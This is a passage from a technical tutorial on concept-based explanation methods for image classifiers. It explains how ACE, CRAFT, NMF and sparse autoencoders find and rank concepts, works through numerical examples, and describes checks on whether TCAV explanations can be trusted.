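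Two later retests, both by designers of rival methods, were less favourable to ACE. In *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025) plotted accuracy against the share of pixels hidden, using 500 images from ten ImageNet classes. When they started from a blank image and added ACE's concepts in order of importance, the result was close to random. But they used only concepts found in at least 75% of the images, which may have excluded some of ACE's best ones. *FACE* reports insertion scores on ImageNet of 0.69 for ACE and 0.93 for CRAFT, where the score is roughly the average accuracy as concepts are added back one by one. ACE's ranking seems to carry information, but I wouldn't rely on the original 80% figures.

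Ghorbani and colleagues also tested whether the network can recognize a class from its concepts without the object's structure. They scattered examples of a class's four most important concepts over a blank image, made 100 such images per class and gave them to the network. For 20 classes, including zebra, the network chose the right class for more than 80% of the images. For more than half of the classes, it was right more than 40% of the time. A random guess among the 1,000 classes would be right 0.1% of the time. The network recognized "zebra" from scattered pieces of zebra skin and "basketball" from scattered pieces of jersey.

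### Following up the basketball jerseys

ACE may lead a developer to the hypothesis that a network's "basketball" class depends more on jerseys than on the ball. The likely cause is the training data, since 48 of the 50 training photographs checked showed jerseys. The developer doesn't yet know how much harm this dependence does. Using jerseys as supporting evidence may be harmless if the network also recognises the ball.

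The next step is to collect real photographs of jerseys without a basketball, and of basketballs without jerseys. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) collected the first kind, photographs with the suspect feature but not the object, for many ImageNet classes. They call a feature harmful if it is enough to trigger the class when the object is absent. Bird feeders were harmful for "hummingbird", because four networks gave that label to photographs of feeders without hummingbirds, including some that showed bees. If the network labelled photographs of volleyball teams "basketball", the developer would know that the jerseys were harmful in the same sense.

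The developer should also check what "jersey" means. Stock and Cisse (2017), in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, used a different method to study the basketball class in another ImageNet network, ResNet-101. They looked for the photographs whose label was hardest to change with small, deliberate changes to the pixels. Black people appeared in about 78% of these photographs, compared with 53% of the training photographs. They then found pairs of similar photographs online that differed mainly in the skin colour of the people. The network labelled every photograph of a Black person "basketball" and gave the others different labels. When they ranked the segments of one basketball photograph by importance, the top ones showed the player's jersey and skin.

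This was a different network, so the result doesn't prove that ACE's jersey cluster was partly about skin. But a segment cut from a player's chest can easily include an arm or a neck, and someone who glances at the cluster and labels it "jersey" may miss the more serious problem. Paired photographs like Stock and Cisse's would settle whether skin played a part.

If the dependence is harmful, the developer can add training photographs that break the pattern and retrain. Neuhaus and colleagues offer a repair without retraining, called SpuFix. They split the class score into a sum of contributions from different components of the late activations, and subtract the contribution of each harmful component whenever it is positive:

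$$f_k^{\text{SpuFix}}(x) = f_k(x) - \sum_{l \in S_k} \max\{\alpha_l(x), 0\}.$$

Here $f_k(x)$ is the logit of class $k$, $\alpha_l(x)$ is the contribution of component $l$, and $S_k$ is the set of components people marked as harmful. If a feeder adds 3 to a hummingbird logit of 12, the repaired logit is 9. Subtracting the harmful contributions reduced the networks' dependence on harmful features with almost no loss of test accuracy.

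SpuFix may work less well for jerseys than for feeders, because its components describe how photographs within a class differ from the class average, and a feature present in 48 of 50 photographs is largely part of that average. ACE has the opposite bias, because its clean-up favours common features.

### Where ACE goes wrong

That clean-up can remove what a developer is looking for. Feeders are clearly visible in 15% of the hummingbird training photographs, or seven or eight in a sample of 50. ACE would keep a cluster drawn from so few photographs only if it had more than 100 segments, about 13 from each. Another 15% show part of a feeder, so a cluster that combined them all might be kept with just over 50. The same problem would arise with a hospital tag on a tenth of the arthritis X-rays. The output would not show that the tag had ever formed a cluster, so failing to find such a fault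 is weak evidence that the network doesn't have one.

ACE also discards most of its segments. With 25 clusters of at most 40 segments, it keeps no more than 1,000 of the roughly 7,250 it started with. Some of the discarded segments are redundant, since every part of a photograph appears in three segments, but ACE doesn't measure how much the rest mattered. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) made this their main objection in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*. Their method, ICE, rebuilds the activations from the concepts and runs the rest of the network on the result. If the predictions change, the concepts have left something out. Of the three ways of finding concepts they compared, clustering reproduced the original predictions worst.

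One reason is that k-means puts every segment in exactly one cluster. Suppose a layer had only two numbers, with the jersey cluster centred on (4, 0) and the skin cluster on (0, 4). A segment showing both might have the activation (2.2, 1.8). It lies 2.5 from the jersey centre and 3.1 from the skin centre, so ACE either assigns it to the jersey cluster, ignoring the skin, or discards it as an outlier. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which ICE and CRAFT use, can instead represent the segment as 0.55 of one concept plus 0.45 of the other. In their paper on unifying these methods, Fel and colleagues describe NMF as k-means with its constraints relaxed.

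Better reconstruction doesn't guarantee a better ranking. In *FACE*'s deletion test on ImageNet, where a higher score means removing the top concepts did more damage, ACE scored 0.51 and ICE 0.48, while CRAFT scored 0.75.

The grey filling and the stretching can also cause problems. The network never trained on fragments surrounded by grey, and Grobrügge and colleagues point out that stretching distorts a segment's proportions and discards its original size. As a result, the members of a cluster may share an outline or an amount of grey but no recognisable content. However, stretching can help group similar segments of different sizes. Ghorbani and colleagues found two car windows in the same cluster although one was twice the size of the other. ICE avoids both filling and stretching by running whole photographs through the network and taking the activation at each position. CRAFT uses rectangular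 crops, which need resizing but no filling, and Fel and colleagues argue that modern networks handle crops well because they often train on them. Grobrügge and colleagues keep irregular segments but stop the filled area from influencing the activations.

ACE also relies on the network to measure how similar segments are, which can fail badly when the network was trained on data other than ImageNet. In *A Framework to Learn with Interpretation* (2020), researchers tried ACE on networks trained on CIFAR, a set of very small photographs, and QuickDraw, a set of simple drawings. They used 12 clusters and cut each image into only five segments, because with more, the pieces were often too small to be meaningful. The CIFAR clusters mixed background with random parts of objects and had almost no consistency. The researchers attributed this to the networks not having been trained on ImageNet. They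 were proposing an alternative to ACE, but the result still matters for anyone who wants to use ACE on a small network of their own.

Even on ImageNet, some clusters made little sense to people. Ghorbani and colleagues report that none of these reached the top five in any of their 100 classes, which suggests that a short list is safer than a long one. But duplicates can reach the top. One class had separate clusters for wavy, calm and shiny sea, all with similarly high scores. The network may represent the three differently, or k-means may have split one concept into three. A user who counts them separately will underestimate how much the class depends on the sea, and the duplicates may push another concept off the short list.

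### What the user still decides

The concepts ACE lists depend on the chosen layer and number of clusters. Huang and colleagues kept the original segment counts in their software but used a different layer, mixed4c, and 10 clusters instead of 25. Both choices are valid, but an earlier layer will tend to group segments by texture, and fewer clusters will merge concepts that the original settings keep apart. CRAFT depends less on one layer because it splits unclear concepts again at an earlier layer, but like *FACE*, it still needs the number of concepts in advance. Grobrügge and colleagues set this number from the average number of segments per image, and Zhang and colleagues suggest choosing settings by how well the concepts reproduce the network's predictions. ACE has no such criterion, so the practical check is to run it with several settings and see which concepts recur.

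The user also chooses the photographs. Ghorbani and colleagues drew theirs at random from the class's training images, which is sensible for finding common features. Someone looking for a rare fault would do better to add photographs the network misclassifies, or to loosen the rules for keeping a cluster and accept more meaningless ones.

The released ACE code supports GoogLeNet and Inception-V3. Running it on another network takes model engineering, because the user has to write a wrapper that returns activations and gradients at the chosen layer. Choosing the layer, the clusters and the rules for which clusters to keep takes xAI expertise. The defaults let the user skip these choices, but they may not suit the data.

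A person then has to name the groups, merge duplicates such as the three seas, and set aside meaningless clusters. Anyone can do this for police vans, but retinal scans require someone who would recognise an aneurysm in a stretched fragment on a grey background.

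## Running CRAFT to find concepts and locate them in images

To run CRAFT, the user supplies only a set of images and a trained network split in two at a chosen layer. Like ACE, CRAFT does not require the user to provide example images of each concept.

### From predictions to a table of activations

Fel and colleagues select the images by the network's prediction and ignore the true labels. To explain "shovel", they take the images that the network classifies as shovels, including mistakes such as the astronaut on the Moon. They do this because they want to explain the network's decisions rather than those of the people who labelled the pictures, and using only correctly classified shovels would hide some of the network's biases and failures.

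A newcomer can easily miss this step. The instructions for Fel and colleagues' software package specify images "from a class you want to explain", preferably at least 500, and many people would load the folder labelled "shovel", which doesn't contain the astronaut. Selecting images by prediction, however, excludes the shovels that the network mistakes for something else. Anyone who wants to know why the network misses them has to examine those pictures separately.

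CRAFT then takes random rectangular crops from the images and enlarges each one to the size the network expects. The crop size limits which concepts the method can find. In a 224×224-pixel photograph, a 64×64 crop covers 8% of the area and an 80×80 crop covers 13%, so these crops will often show a wheel but seldom a whole truck.

Each crop goes through the first part of the network, $g$. In the networks Fel and colleagues used, the chosen layer produces a set of measurements at each position in the crop, and CRAFT averages each measurement over all positions, a step called global average pooling. A layer with 2,000 measurements at each of 8 × 8 positions then yields 2,000 numbers per crop instead of 128,000. The averages show how strongly the layer responded to something in the crop, but not where it was. Fel and colleagues see this as an advantage over ICE, which they argue treats grass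 at the top of a picture and grass at the bottom as two different concepts.

The result is a table $A$ with one row for each of the $n$ crops and one column for each of the $p$ averaged measurements.

### Splitting the table into concepts

CRAFT uses non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) to approximate this table by the product of two smaller ones:

$$(U, W) = \underset{U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0}{\arg\min}\; \frac{1}{2} \lVert A - UW^{\mathsf T} \rVert_F^2.$$

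The user chooses the number of concepts, $r$. The table $U$ has $n$ rows and $r$ columns, and gives the amount of each concept in each crop. $W$ has $p$ rows and $r$ columns, and each column is a concept's direction in activation space, the counterpart of a CAV in TCAV. The sign $\mathsf T$ means that $W$ is turned on its side, so that each concept becomes a row. The double bars with the $F$ and the square stand for the sum of the squared differences between the entries of $A$ and those of $UW^{\mathsf T}$. "Arg min" asks for the pair of tables that makes this sum as small as possible, and the conditions $\ge 0$ rule out negative entries. (The half in front only makes the derivatives tidier.)

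A small example has three crops, three measurements and two concepts:

$$\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}}_{U} \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}}_{W^{\mathsf T}} = \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}}_{A}.$$

Suppose the class is "chain saw" and people have looked at the crops and named the concepts "blade" and "jeans". The first crop contains two units of blade and no jeans, so its activation is 2 × (1, 0, 1) = (2, 0, 2). The third contains one unit of each, so its activation is (1, 0, 1) + (0, 2, 1) = (1, 2, 2). Because none of these numbers are negative, concepts can only add to an activation. Fel and colleagues chose NMF partly because this lets people read a crop as a sum of parts.

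The software starts with only $A$ and has to find $U$ and $W$. It fixes one table, finds the best values for the other, then swaps, and repeats until the error stops falling. To see what a concept looks like, the user displays the crops with the largest amounts of it.

### Ranking the concepts

NMF finds concepts that help reconstruct the activations, but the prediction may hardly depend on some of them. CRAFT therefore measures importance in a separate step. It randomly varies the amount of each concept and records how much the class score changes.

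To do this, it draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each concept, called a mask. A mask of 0 removes the concept, 1 leaves it alone and 0.5 halves it. CRAFT rebuilds the activation from the masked amounts and runs the second part of the network, $h$, on the result:

$$Y = h\big((U \odot M)\,W^{\mathsf T}\big).$$

Here $M$ is the set of masks, $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry, and $Y$ is the class score that comes out. The total Sobol index of concept $i$ is

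$$S_i^T = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{M_{\sim i}}\big[\mathbb{V}_{M_i}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathbb{V}(Y)}.$$

The superscript $T$ stands for "total", $M_i$ is the mask of concept $i$, and $M_{\sim i}$ is the set of all the other masks. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average, and $\mathbb{V}$ is the variance, which measures how widely a number is spread around its average. The numerator is the variance of the score when only the mask of concept $i$ varies, averaged over many settings of the other masks. The denominator is the variance of the score when all the masks vary together. The index is therefore the share of the variation in the score that involves concept $i$, alone or in combination with others.

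In the example, let the class score be $3a_1 + 0.5a_2$, where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the first two measurements. The third crop contains one unit of each concept, so its masked activation is $(M_1, 2M_2, M_1 + M_2)$ and its score is $3M_1 + M_2$. A random number spread evenly between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12, and multiplying it by 3 multiplies the variance by 9. Blade therefore contributes 9/12 to the variance and jeans contributes 1/12, for a total of 10/12, which gives indices of 0.9 and 0.1.

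TCAV can't separate the two concepts. For every crop, the class score rises in the direction of blade and in the direction of jeans, so both have a TCAV score of 1. TCAV can separate them if the class score is $3a_1 - 0.5a_2$, because jeans then count against "chain saw". The Sobol indices stay the same, because variance doesn't depend on the sign of a change.

| Class score | Concept | Total Sobol index | TCAV score | Third crop's score when the concept is removed |
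|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3a_1 + 0.5a_2$ | blade | 0.9 | 1 | falls from 4 to 1 |
| $3a_1 + 0.5a_2$ | jeans | 0.1 | 1 | falls from 4 to 3 |
| $3a_1 - 0.5a_2$ | blade | 0.9 | 1 | falls from 2 to −1 |
| $3a_1 - 0.5a_2$ | jeans | 0.1 | 0 | rises from 2 to 3 |

A user who sees a high Sobol index should therefore remove the concept and check which way the score moves.

The index also does not measure the absolute size of the effect. The first crop contains only blade, and its score ranges from 0 to 6 as the mask varies. The second contains only jeans, and the original class score for it ranges only from 0 to 1. In each crop a single concept causes all the variation, so that concept's index is 1.

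In both versions of the class score, the indices add up to 1 because neither concept's contribution depends on the other. If the network responded only to blade and jeans together, with a score of $M_1 \times M_2$, each concept would have an index of 4/7, or about 0.57. Unlike a slope at one point, the indices can reveal this dependence. They add up to more than 1 because the total index counts the shared effect once for each concept.

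On a real network, CRAFT estimates each concept's importance from a sample of masks instead of calculating it exactly. Fel and colleagues' manual for Xplique, a library of explanation methods that includes CRAFT, gives a default of 32 sampling designs. With so few, the order of the minor concepts is probably rough, so it makes sense to raise the number before relying on that order.

### Does the Sobol ranking match the network?

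Fel and colleagues compared Sobol and TCAV rankings of concepts by deletion and insertion. For deletion, they removed concepts from the rebuilt activation, most important first, and plotted the fall in the class score. For insertion, they added concepts in the same order and plotted the rise. A better ranking produces a steeper curve. They ran the tests with five random seeds, using 100,000 randomly chosen ImageNet images for each. The Sobol ranking gave steeper curves in both tests, and still did when they replaced NMF with three other ways of factorising the activations.

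That test is large, but it covers only one network, a ResNet50V2. Part of the advantage probably comes from ties between TCAV scores. Near the output, many of these scores are 0 or 1, as in the example, so they don't determine which of the tied concepts to remove first.

Sobol indices aren't the best ranking either. In a later paper unifying these methods, Fel and colleagues proved which rankings are optimal for deletion and insertion when the concepts come from the penultimate layer, the last one before the class scores. The score there is a weighted sum of the activations, so each concept makes a fixed contribution, such as +3 for blade and +1 for jeans in the third crop. The best order removes the largest contribution first. Four methods always produce this order. The simplest, occlusion, sets each concept to zero in turn and records the drop in the score.

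Sobol indices are not among the four because they ignore whether a concept raises or lowers the score. For a weighted sum, a concept's index is its squared contribution divided by the sum of all the squared contributions, so a concept that lowers the score by 3 ranks the same as one that raises it by 3. The Sobol ranking is certain to be optimal only if no concept lowers the score. Fel and colleagues switched to integrated gradients, one of the four, for the rest of that paper. At earlier layers the proof doesn't apply, and the ability of Sobol indices to capture combinations of concepts may matter more.

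The later paper also ranks concepts separately for each image, which can reveal failures that a class-wide ranking misses. For "lemon", peel texture was the most important concept in 90% of the images. The network classified one orange as a lemon because of its peel, and a cathedral roof as a lemon because of its wedge shape. When the most important concept was a pile of round yellow objects, the network was right only 40% of the time.

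### Splitting an unclear concept

Some of the groups that CRAFT returns make no sense to people. Fel and colleagues attribute this to the classifier's need to separate the classes at its last layer. As the network nears its output, it gradually pulls the images of each class together, which can merge different concepts.

If one group of "parachute" crops seems to mix several things, the user can split it at an earlier layer, where those things may still be separate. CRAFT takes the 10% of all the crops that express the unclear concept most, runs them through the network up to the earlier layer, and applies NMF to the activations there. This produces sub-concepts, which the user can split again in the same way. In Fel and colleagues' tests, people usually judged that a crop fitted the sub-concept better than the original group.

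Each split leaves a tenth of the crops, so a set of 5,000 shrinks to 500 and then to 50, and 50 crops aren't many to factorise into several concepts. The user also has to decide which groups are unclear. Xplique's manual describes the recursive step as one of CRAFT's three ingredients but documents no function that performs it, so the user has to select the crops and run the method again.

### From a concept back to the pixels

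To find "jeans" in a photograph, CRAFT must compute how the amount of that concept would change if each pixel changed slightly. Software can readily compute how the activation depends on the pixels. Computing how the concept amounts depend on the activation is harder, because no simple formula produces them. Instead, CRAFT keeps $W$ fixed and searches for the non-negative amounts that best rebuild the photograph's activation.

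It gets round this with implicit differentiation, which uses the conditions that the best amounts have to satisfy. In the example, as long as both amounts are positive, they satisfy

$$2u_1 + u_2 = a_1 + a_3, \qquad u_1 + 5u_2 = 2a_2 + a_3,$$

where $u_1$ is the amount of blade and $u_2$ the amount of jeans. For the third crop's activation, (1, 2, 2), the solution is one unit of each. Now raise $a_1$ by 0.09. The right side of the first equation grows by 0.09 and the second stays the same, so $u_1$ has to rise by 0.05 and $u_2$ to fall by 0.01. These changes are the slopes that CRAFT needs, and it gets them without repeating the search.

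Ignoring the ban on negative amounts would simplify the calculation but give wrong slopes. For the activation (3, 0, 0), the result would be 1.67 units of blade and −0.33 of jeans. The correct amounts are 1.5 and 0, and the amount of jeans stays at 0 when the activation changes slightly. The standard NMF software doesn't return all the quantities that implicit differentiation needs, so Fel and colleagues wrote their own solver.

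CRAFT then multiplies these slopes by the ordinary slopes from the activation back to the pixels. This lets a saliency method that normally explains a class score explain the amount of a single concept instead. Fel and colleagues call the result a concept attribution map. A user can also make one without gradients by covering parts of the photograph and recording how much the amount of the concept falls.

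Two of Xplique's default settings can mislead users. The map shows only the values above the 90th percentile, so a faint concept and a strong one can both appear to cover about a tenth of the picture. The combined display for one image orders the concepts by their importance for the whole class, so a user trying to explain a mistake should switch to their importance for that image.

For the astronaut, the maps show where in the photograph the network supposedly detected "dirt" and "ski pants". Fel and colleagues suggest that the training images probably included no astronaut's trousers, so the network treated them as ski pants. That is plausible, but CRAFT would have had difficulty producing any other explanation, because it has to describe the photograph using concepts from images the network classifies as "shovel", and those concepts probably don't include "spacesuit".

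In the example, suppose a new photograph has the activation (0, 0, 3), which resembles neither concept. CRAFT would still report 1.33 units of blade and 0.33 of jeans. The rebuilt activation is (1.33, 0.67, 1.67), which is a distance of 2 from the real one, whose length is only 3. Under the original class score, the network gives the real activation a score of 0 and the rebuilt one a score of 4.33, so the concept amounts would explain a prediction that the network didn't make for this photograph.

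Before accepting an explanation like the ski pants, the user should use ICE's check to see whether the rebuilt activation gets the same score as the real one. Painting over the trousers and running the network again would test the explanation more directly. *FACE* builds a similar check into the factorisation. It adds a penalty to the NMF objective, the KL divergence, which grows as the predictions from the rebuilt activations move away from the original ones.

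### Choices that NMF leaves open

Different pairs of tables can rebuild the same activations equally well. Suppose every crop in the example showed both blade and jeans, in amounts of (2, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 1). The activations would be (2, 2, 3), (1, 4, 3) and (1, 2, 2). NMF could recover the blade and the jeans as its concepts, but it could also use the first two activations as concepts and rebuild the last by adding one third of each. Both answers are exact and contain no negative numbers. The Sobol indices for the last crop are 0.9 and 0.1 with the first answer and 0.66 and 0.34 with the second, although the network and the activations are the same.

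The ambiguity arises because the blade and jeans always appear together. Adding crops that show only one of them, as in the original example, removes the ambiguity. Fel and colleagues found little variation between runs in their fidelity tests, but they acknowledge that the answer isn't guaranteed to be unique. They also warn that a class with very few images may not provide enough data for NMF.

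The user has to choose the number of concepts without much guidance. Fel and colleagues used 25 in the CRAFT paper, Xplique's default is 20, and the example code uses 10. The user can't choose the number from the reconstruction error alone, because adding a concept never increases the lowest achievable error.

Fel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the concepts CRAFT finds are hard to label, and that choosing a label can introduce confirmation bias.

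CRAFT's strictest limit is that it requires the network's activations to have no negative values, because a sum of non-negative parts can't equal a negative number. Many older networks meet this condition because they use ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. Vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and process them together, generally produce both positive and negative activations.

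### Four methods for one problem

Researchers have looked for replacements for NMF among its relatives. Fel and colleagues showed that ACE, ICE and CRAFT all solve a problem called dictionary learning. Each approximates the table of activations by amounts multiplied by concept directions, and the collection of directions is the dictionary. The methods differ in the restrictions they impose:

- K-means, which ACE uses, allows each piece of an image exactly one concept.
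- Principal component analysis (PCA), one of the options in ICE, requires the concept directions to be at right angles to each other and allows negative amounts.
- NMF, used by CRAFT and also available in ICE, requires both the amounts and the directions to be non-negative.
- A sparse autoencoder trains a small neural network to compute the amounts, and allows only a few of them to differ from zero.

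Fel and colleagues compared the three older methods on the last layer of several networks. The table shows their results for a ResNet50, averaged over ten ImageNet classes. The last column measures how much the concepts change when the method runs on different subsets of the data.

| Method | Reconstruction error | Share of amounts equal to zero | Shift between subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0% | 0.38 |
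| NMF | 0.57 | 44% | 0.14 |
| K-means | 0.66 | 95% | 0.08 |

NMF rebuilds the activations almost as well as PCA and is much more stable, so it is a sensible default for a network without negative activations.

### Sparse autoencoders for vision transformers

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has two parts. The encoder turns an activation $e$ into a list of concept amounts $z$, and the decoder turns the amounts back into an approximate activation $\hat{e}$:

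$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(e - b) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{e} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b.$$

$W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ are tables of learned weights, and $b$ and $b_{\text{enc}}$ are lists of constants. The function $\sigma$ sets most of the amounts to zero. The common TopK version keeps only the $K$ largest. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a concept direction, like a column of $W$ in CRAFT. These directions can contain negative numbers, so the method works on vision transformers.

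SAEs are also attractive for large tables because they learn from small batches, as other neural networks do, while NMF normally works on the whole table at once. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) attributes the recent interest in SAEs to this batch training and to the ease of applying them to new data. Fel and colleagues had already included SAEs in their 2023 comparison of formulas, and *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes training a network to produce positive, sparse amounts similar to those from NMF.

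SAEs rebuild the activations of large vision models much better than versions of NMF that accept negative numbers. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) compared these methods on DINOv2, a widely used vision transformer, using 2,000 concepts for each method. Semi-NMF lets the concept directions contain negative numbers, and convex NMF builds each direction as a mixture of real activations. In this table, higher similarity between runs is better.

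| Method | Variation in the activations reproduced | Similarity between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-NMF | 67% | 0.93 |
| Convex NMF | 55% | 0.93 |
| TopK SAE | 90% | 0.54 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89% | 0.93 |

*Interpreting the linear structure of vision-language model embedding spaces* (2025) also reports better reconstruction with SAEs than with semi-NMF. This was true of all four kinds of SAE in four models that handle both images and text, when each method used the same number of concepts per input.

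The low similarity is a serious problem for anyone who wants to explain a model, because a second run would give them a different list of concepts. Fel and colleagues changed only the random seed, matched the concepts from different runs as well as they could, and measured how closely the matched directions agreed. They interpreted a value around 0.5 as meaning that roughly half the concepts return and half are new, but the same average could also mean that most concepts return in an altered form. In one case, the second most important concept for "rabbit" had no good match in another run. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) shows theoretically that ordinary SAEs are likely to behave this way, and proposes changes to the design and training that make them more stable.

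The archetypal SAE restricts each concept to a weighted average of real activations, and the relaxed version allows small departures from that average. In the paper that introduced it, the method was also tested on collages of known objects to see whether it finds the right concepts. Each object was matched to the single concept that best indicated whether the object was present. On DINOv2, the archetypal SAE averaged 95% accuracy, compared with 81% for the TopK SAE and 83% for semi-NMF. The TopK SAE rebuilt activations far better than semi-NMF but was no better at isolating the objects.

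More concepts don't necessarily help either. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) matched SAE concepts to features that people had marked in images, such as a bird's striped belly. They then made pairs of images that differed in one feature and checked whether the matching concepts switched on or off. Larger dictionaries of concepts matched the annotations better but often responded less reliably to the change, so Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes. A single feature can also be split between concepts, such as one for stripes and another for the belly, and a user who examines them one at a time may miss the striped belly.

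Users can't rely on any single score to decide which SAE to trust. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) used a language model to explain each concept from captions of image patches, and then to predict from the explanation where else the concept would appear. The accuracy of those predictions didn't correlate with the usual measures of SAE quality, which didn't correlate with each other either.

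Replacing NMF with an SAE changes the amount of work for the user more than the kind of work. CRAFT needs a few hundred images of one class and returns perhaps 20 concepts. Fel and colleagues trained their SAEs on about 1.28 million ImageNet images, with 50 passes over more than 250 million patches for DINOv2, and one of their dictionaries contained 16,000 concepts. One dictionary can serve every class, but training it takes model engineering. The user still has to work out which concepts matter for a given class and what they mean. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats the concepts as hypotheses to test, which is a good way to treat CRAFT's concepts too.

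Locating a concept in an image is easier with a vision transformer, which has a separate activation for each patch. An SAE trained on these activations gives the amount of each concept at each position, without implicit differentiation. But each patch's activation also carries information from the rest of the image. Fel and colleagues found a concept that appeared on barbers but not on their clients, which probably depends on more than the pixels in the patch. A map of such a concept shows where the network represents "barber", but the evidence for it may be elsewhere in the image.

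Someone examining one class in a ReLU network has little reason to switch from NMF. For a vision transformer, semi-NMF is stable but fails to capture much of the activation, so a stabilised SAE seems like the better choice if the user has the resources to train one. A user who chooses an ordinary SAE should train it at least twice and keep only the concepts that reappear each time.

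## Checking whether an explanation can be trusted

A TCAV score can pass the significance test and still reflect something other than the concept it is labelled with, and the concepts from ACE and CRAFT can mislead in similar ways. The user can look for such faults by changing one choice in the analysis at a time and checking whether the conclusion still holds.

### Change the concept pictures

The easiest check is to collect a second folder of concept pictures from a different source and repeat the test. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues tried this in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023), on a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and cornfields. They used two collections of images whose objects people had labelled, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images). For each of 32 concepts, they trained one CAV on each collection.

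Both sets of CAVs recognised their concepts well. Their AUC averaged 92.0% on ADE20k and 88.1% on Pascal. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random picture with the concept above a random one without it, so guessing would give 50%. But the two CAVs for the same concept pointed in very different directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, averaged only 0.087. The supplement to *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* lists values from −0.024 for "rock" to 0.267 for "ceiling".

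How low that similarity is depends on the number of dimensions. The cosine similarity of two random directions in $d$ dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{d}$. These CAVs came from the next-to-last layer of a ResNet18, which normally has 512 numbers, so the standard deviation is about 0.044. Of the 32 concepts, 14 have a similarity more than two standard deviations above zero, while chance would produce about one. So the two versions of a concept share something, but not much. In a layer with 128,000 numbers, the standard deviation would be 0.003, and a similarity of 0.087 would be far beyond chance.

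Ramaswamy and colleagues compared only the CAVs, but dissimilar CAVs can have the same TCAV score. Suppose a layer outputs two numbers and the class logit has the gradient (1, 1) for every image. The CAVs (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, yet both have a sensitivity of 1 and a TCAV score of 1. Similar CAVs can also have different scores. The CAVs (0.995, 0.1) and (0.995, −0.1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but if the gradient is (0, 1) for every image, their TCAV scores are 1 and 0 respectively.

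If the gradient had nothing to do with either CAV, two directions with a similarity of 0.087 would agree on the sign about 53% of the time, barely above chance. If the class does depend on the concept, the gradient may well align with both. So the study shows that the word "rock" doesn't determine a single direction, but not that the scores are wrong. A user should compare the scores from the two folders and check whether the CAV from one can pick out the concept in the other.

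The mismatch probably arises because the collections show different things. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images, and Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, with little of the room. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend concept pictures that resemble the network's training data. In their supplement, they measure this resemblance by retraining the network's last layer on each collection to reproduce the network's own predictions. The retrained layer matched those predictions for 75.7% of ADE20k images and 63.7% of Pascal images, compared with 89.3% for a bird classifier and pictures from the same collection as its training data.

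### Compare the concept with the class

Ramaswamy and colleagues also argue that a concept should be easier to learn than the class it explains. They trained a linear classifier for each concept in Broden, a widely used collection of labelled objects, parts, colours and textures. They measured each classifier's average precision, which is high only if nearly all the pictures it ranks at the top contain the concept. To make the scores comparable, they normalised them as if every concept and class appeared in one picture in 365, so that guessing would score about 0.3%. The median score was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. In a collection of bird photographs, it was 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species.

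A concept can have a high AUC and a low average precision. Suppose one picture in 365 contains a bottle, and the classifier ranks that picture above 92% of the others. Then 29 pictures without a bottle still rank ahead of it.

An explanation such as "the network recognises bathrooms by their bathtubs" assumes that the network can recognise bathtubs. In one comparison, the normalised average precision was 43.3% for the class "bathroom" but 11.1% for the concept "bathtub", 18.8% for "shower" and 39.9% for "toilet". These concepts came from IBD, another method that explains classes by labelled concepts. A classifier that can't detect bathtubs reliably may have learned to detect bathrooms instead, and a CAV made from it would then score high for "bathroom" because it partly represents the class itself.

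Ramaswamy and colleagues call learnability a necessary condition for a correct explanation, which seems too strict. A network can combine weak clues into a reliable answer. If eleven independent clues are each right 70% of the time, a majority vote among them is right 92% of the time, so the class is easier to recognise than any single clue. The comparison was also uneven, because the scene network had been trained on its classes, while each concept got only a linear classifier trained on another network's features, sometimes with just over ten positive pictures. Using features from a scene network instead made no significant difference, but the shortage of pictures remained.

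A user whose classifier does badly on a concept should first collect more pictures of it. If the classifier still does badly on held-out pictures, the CAV doesn't represent the concept well enough to test, even if the network uses the concept.

### Change the layer

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, examined what happens when the user moves to another layer. Let $f$ be the arithmetic that turns the activation $a$ at one layer into the activation at a later one. Two CAVs, $v_1$ at the first layer and $v_2$ at the second, have the same effect on the network if

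$$f(a + v_1) = f(a) + v_2$$

for every image. Even a very simple $f$ can make this impossible. Suppose $f$ is a ReLU and $v_1$ adds 1. An activation of 2 becomes 3, so the output rises by 1. An activation of −3 becomes −2, and the output stays at 0. No single $v_2$ matches both. Nicolson and colleagues proved that the equation can hold only if $f$ is linear, apart from a part that repeats exactly with every step of $v_1$. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, even a $v_2$ that they optimised to match the "striped" CAV from the layer before left an error.

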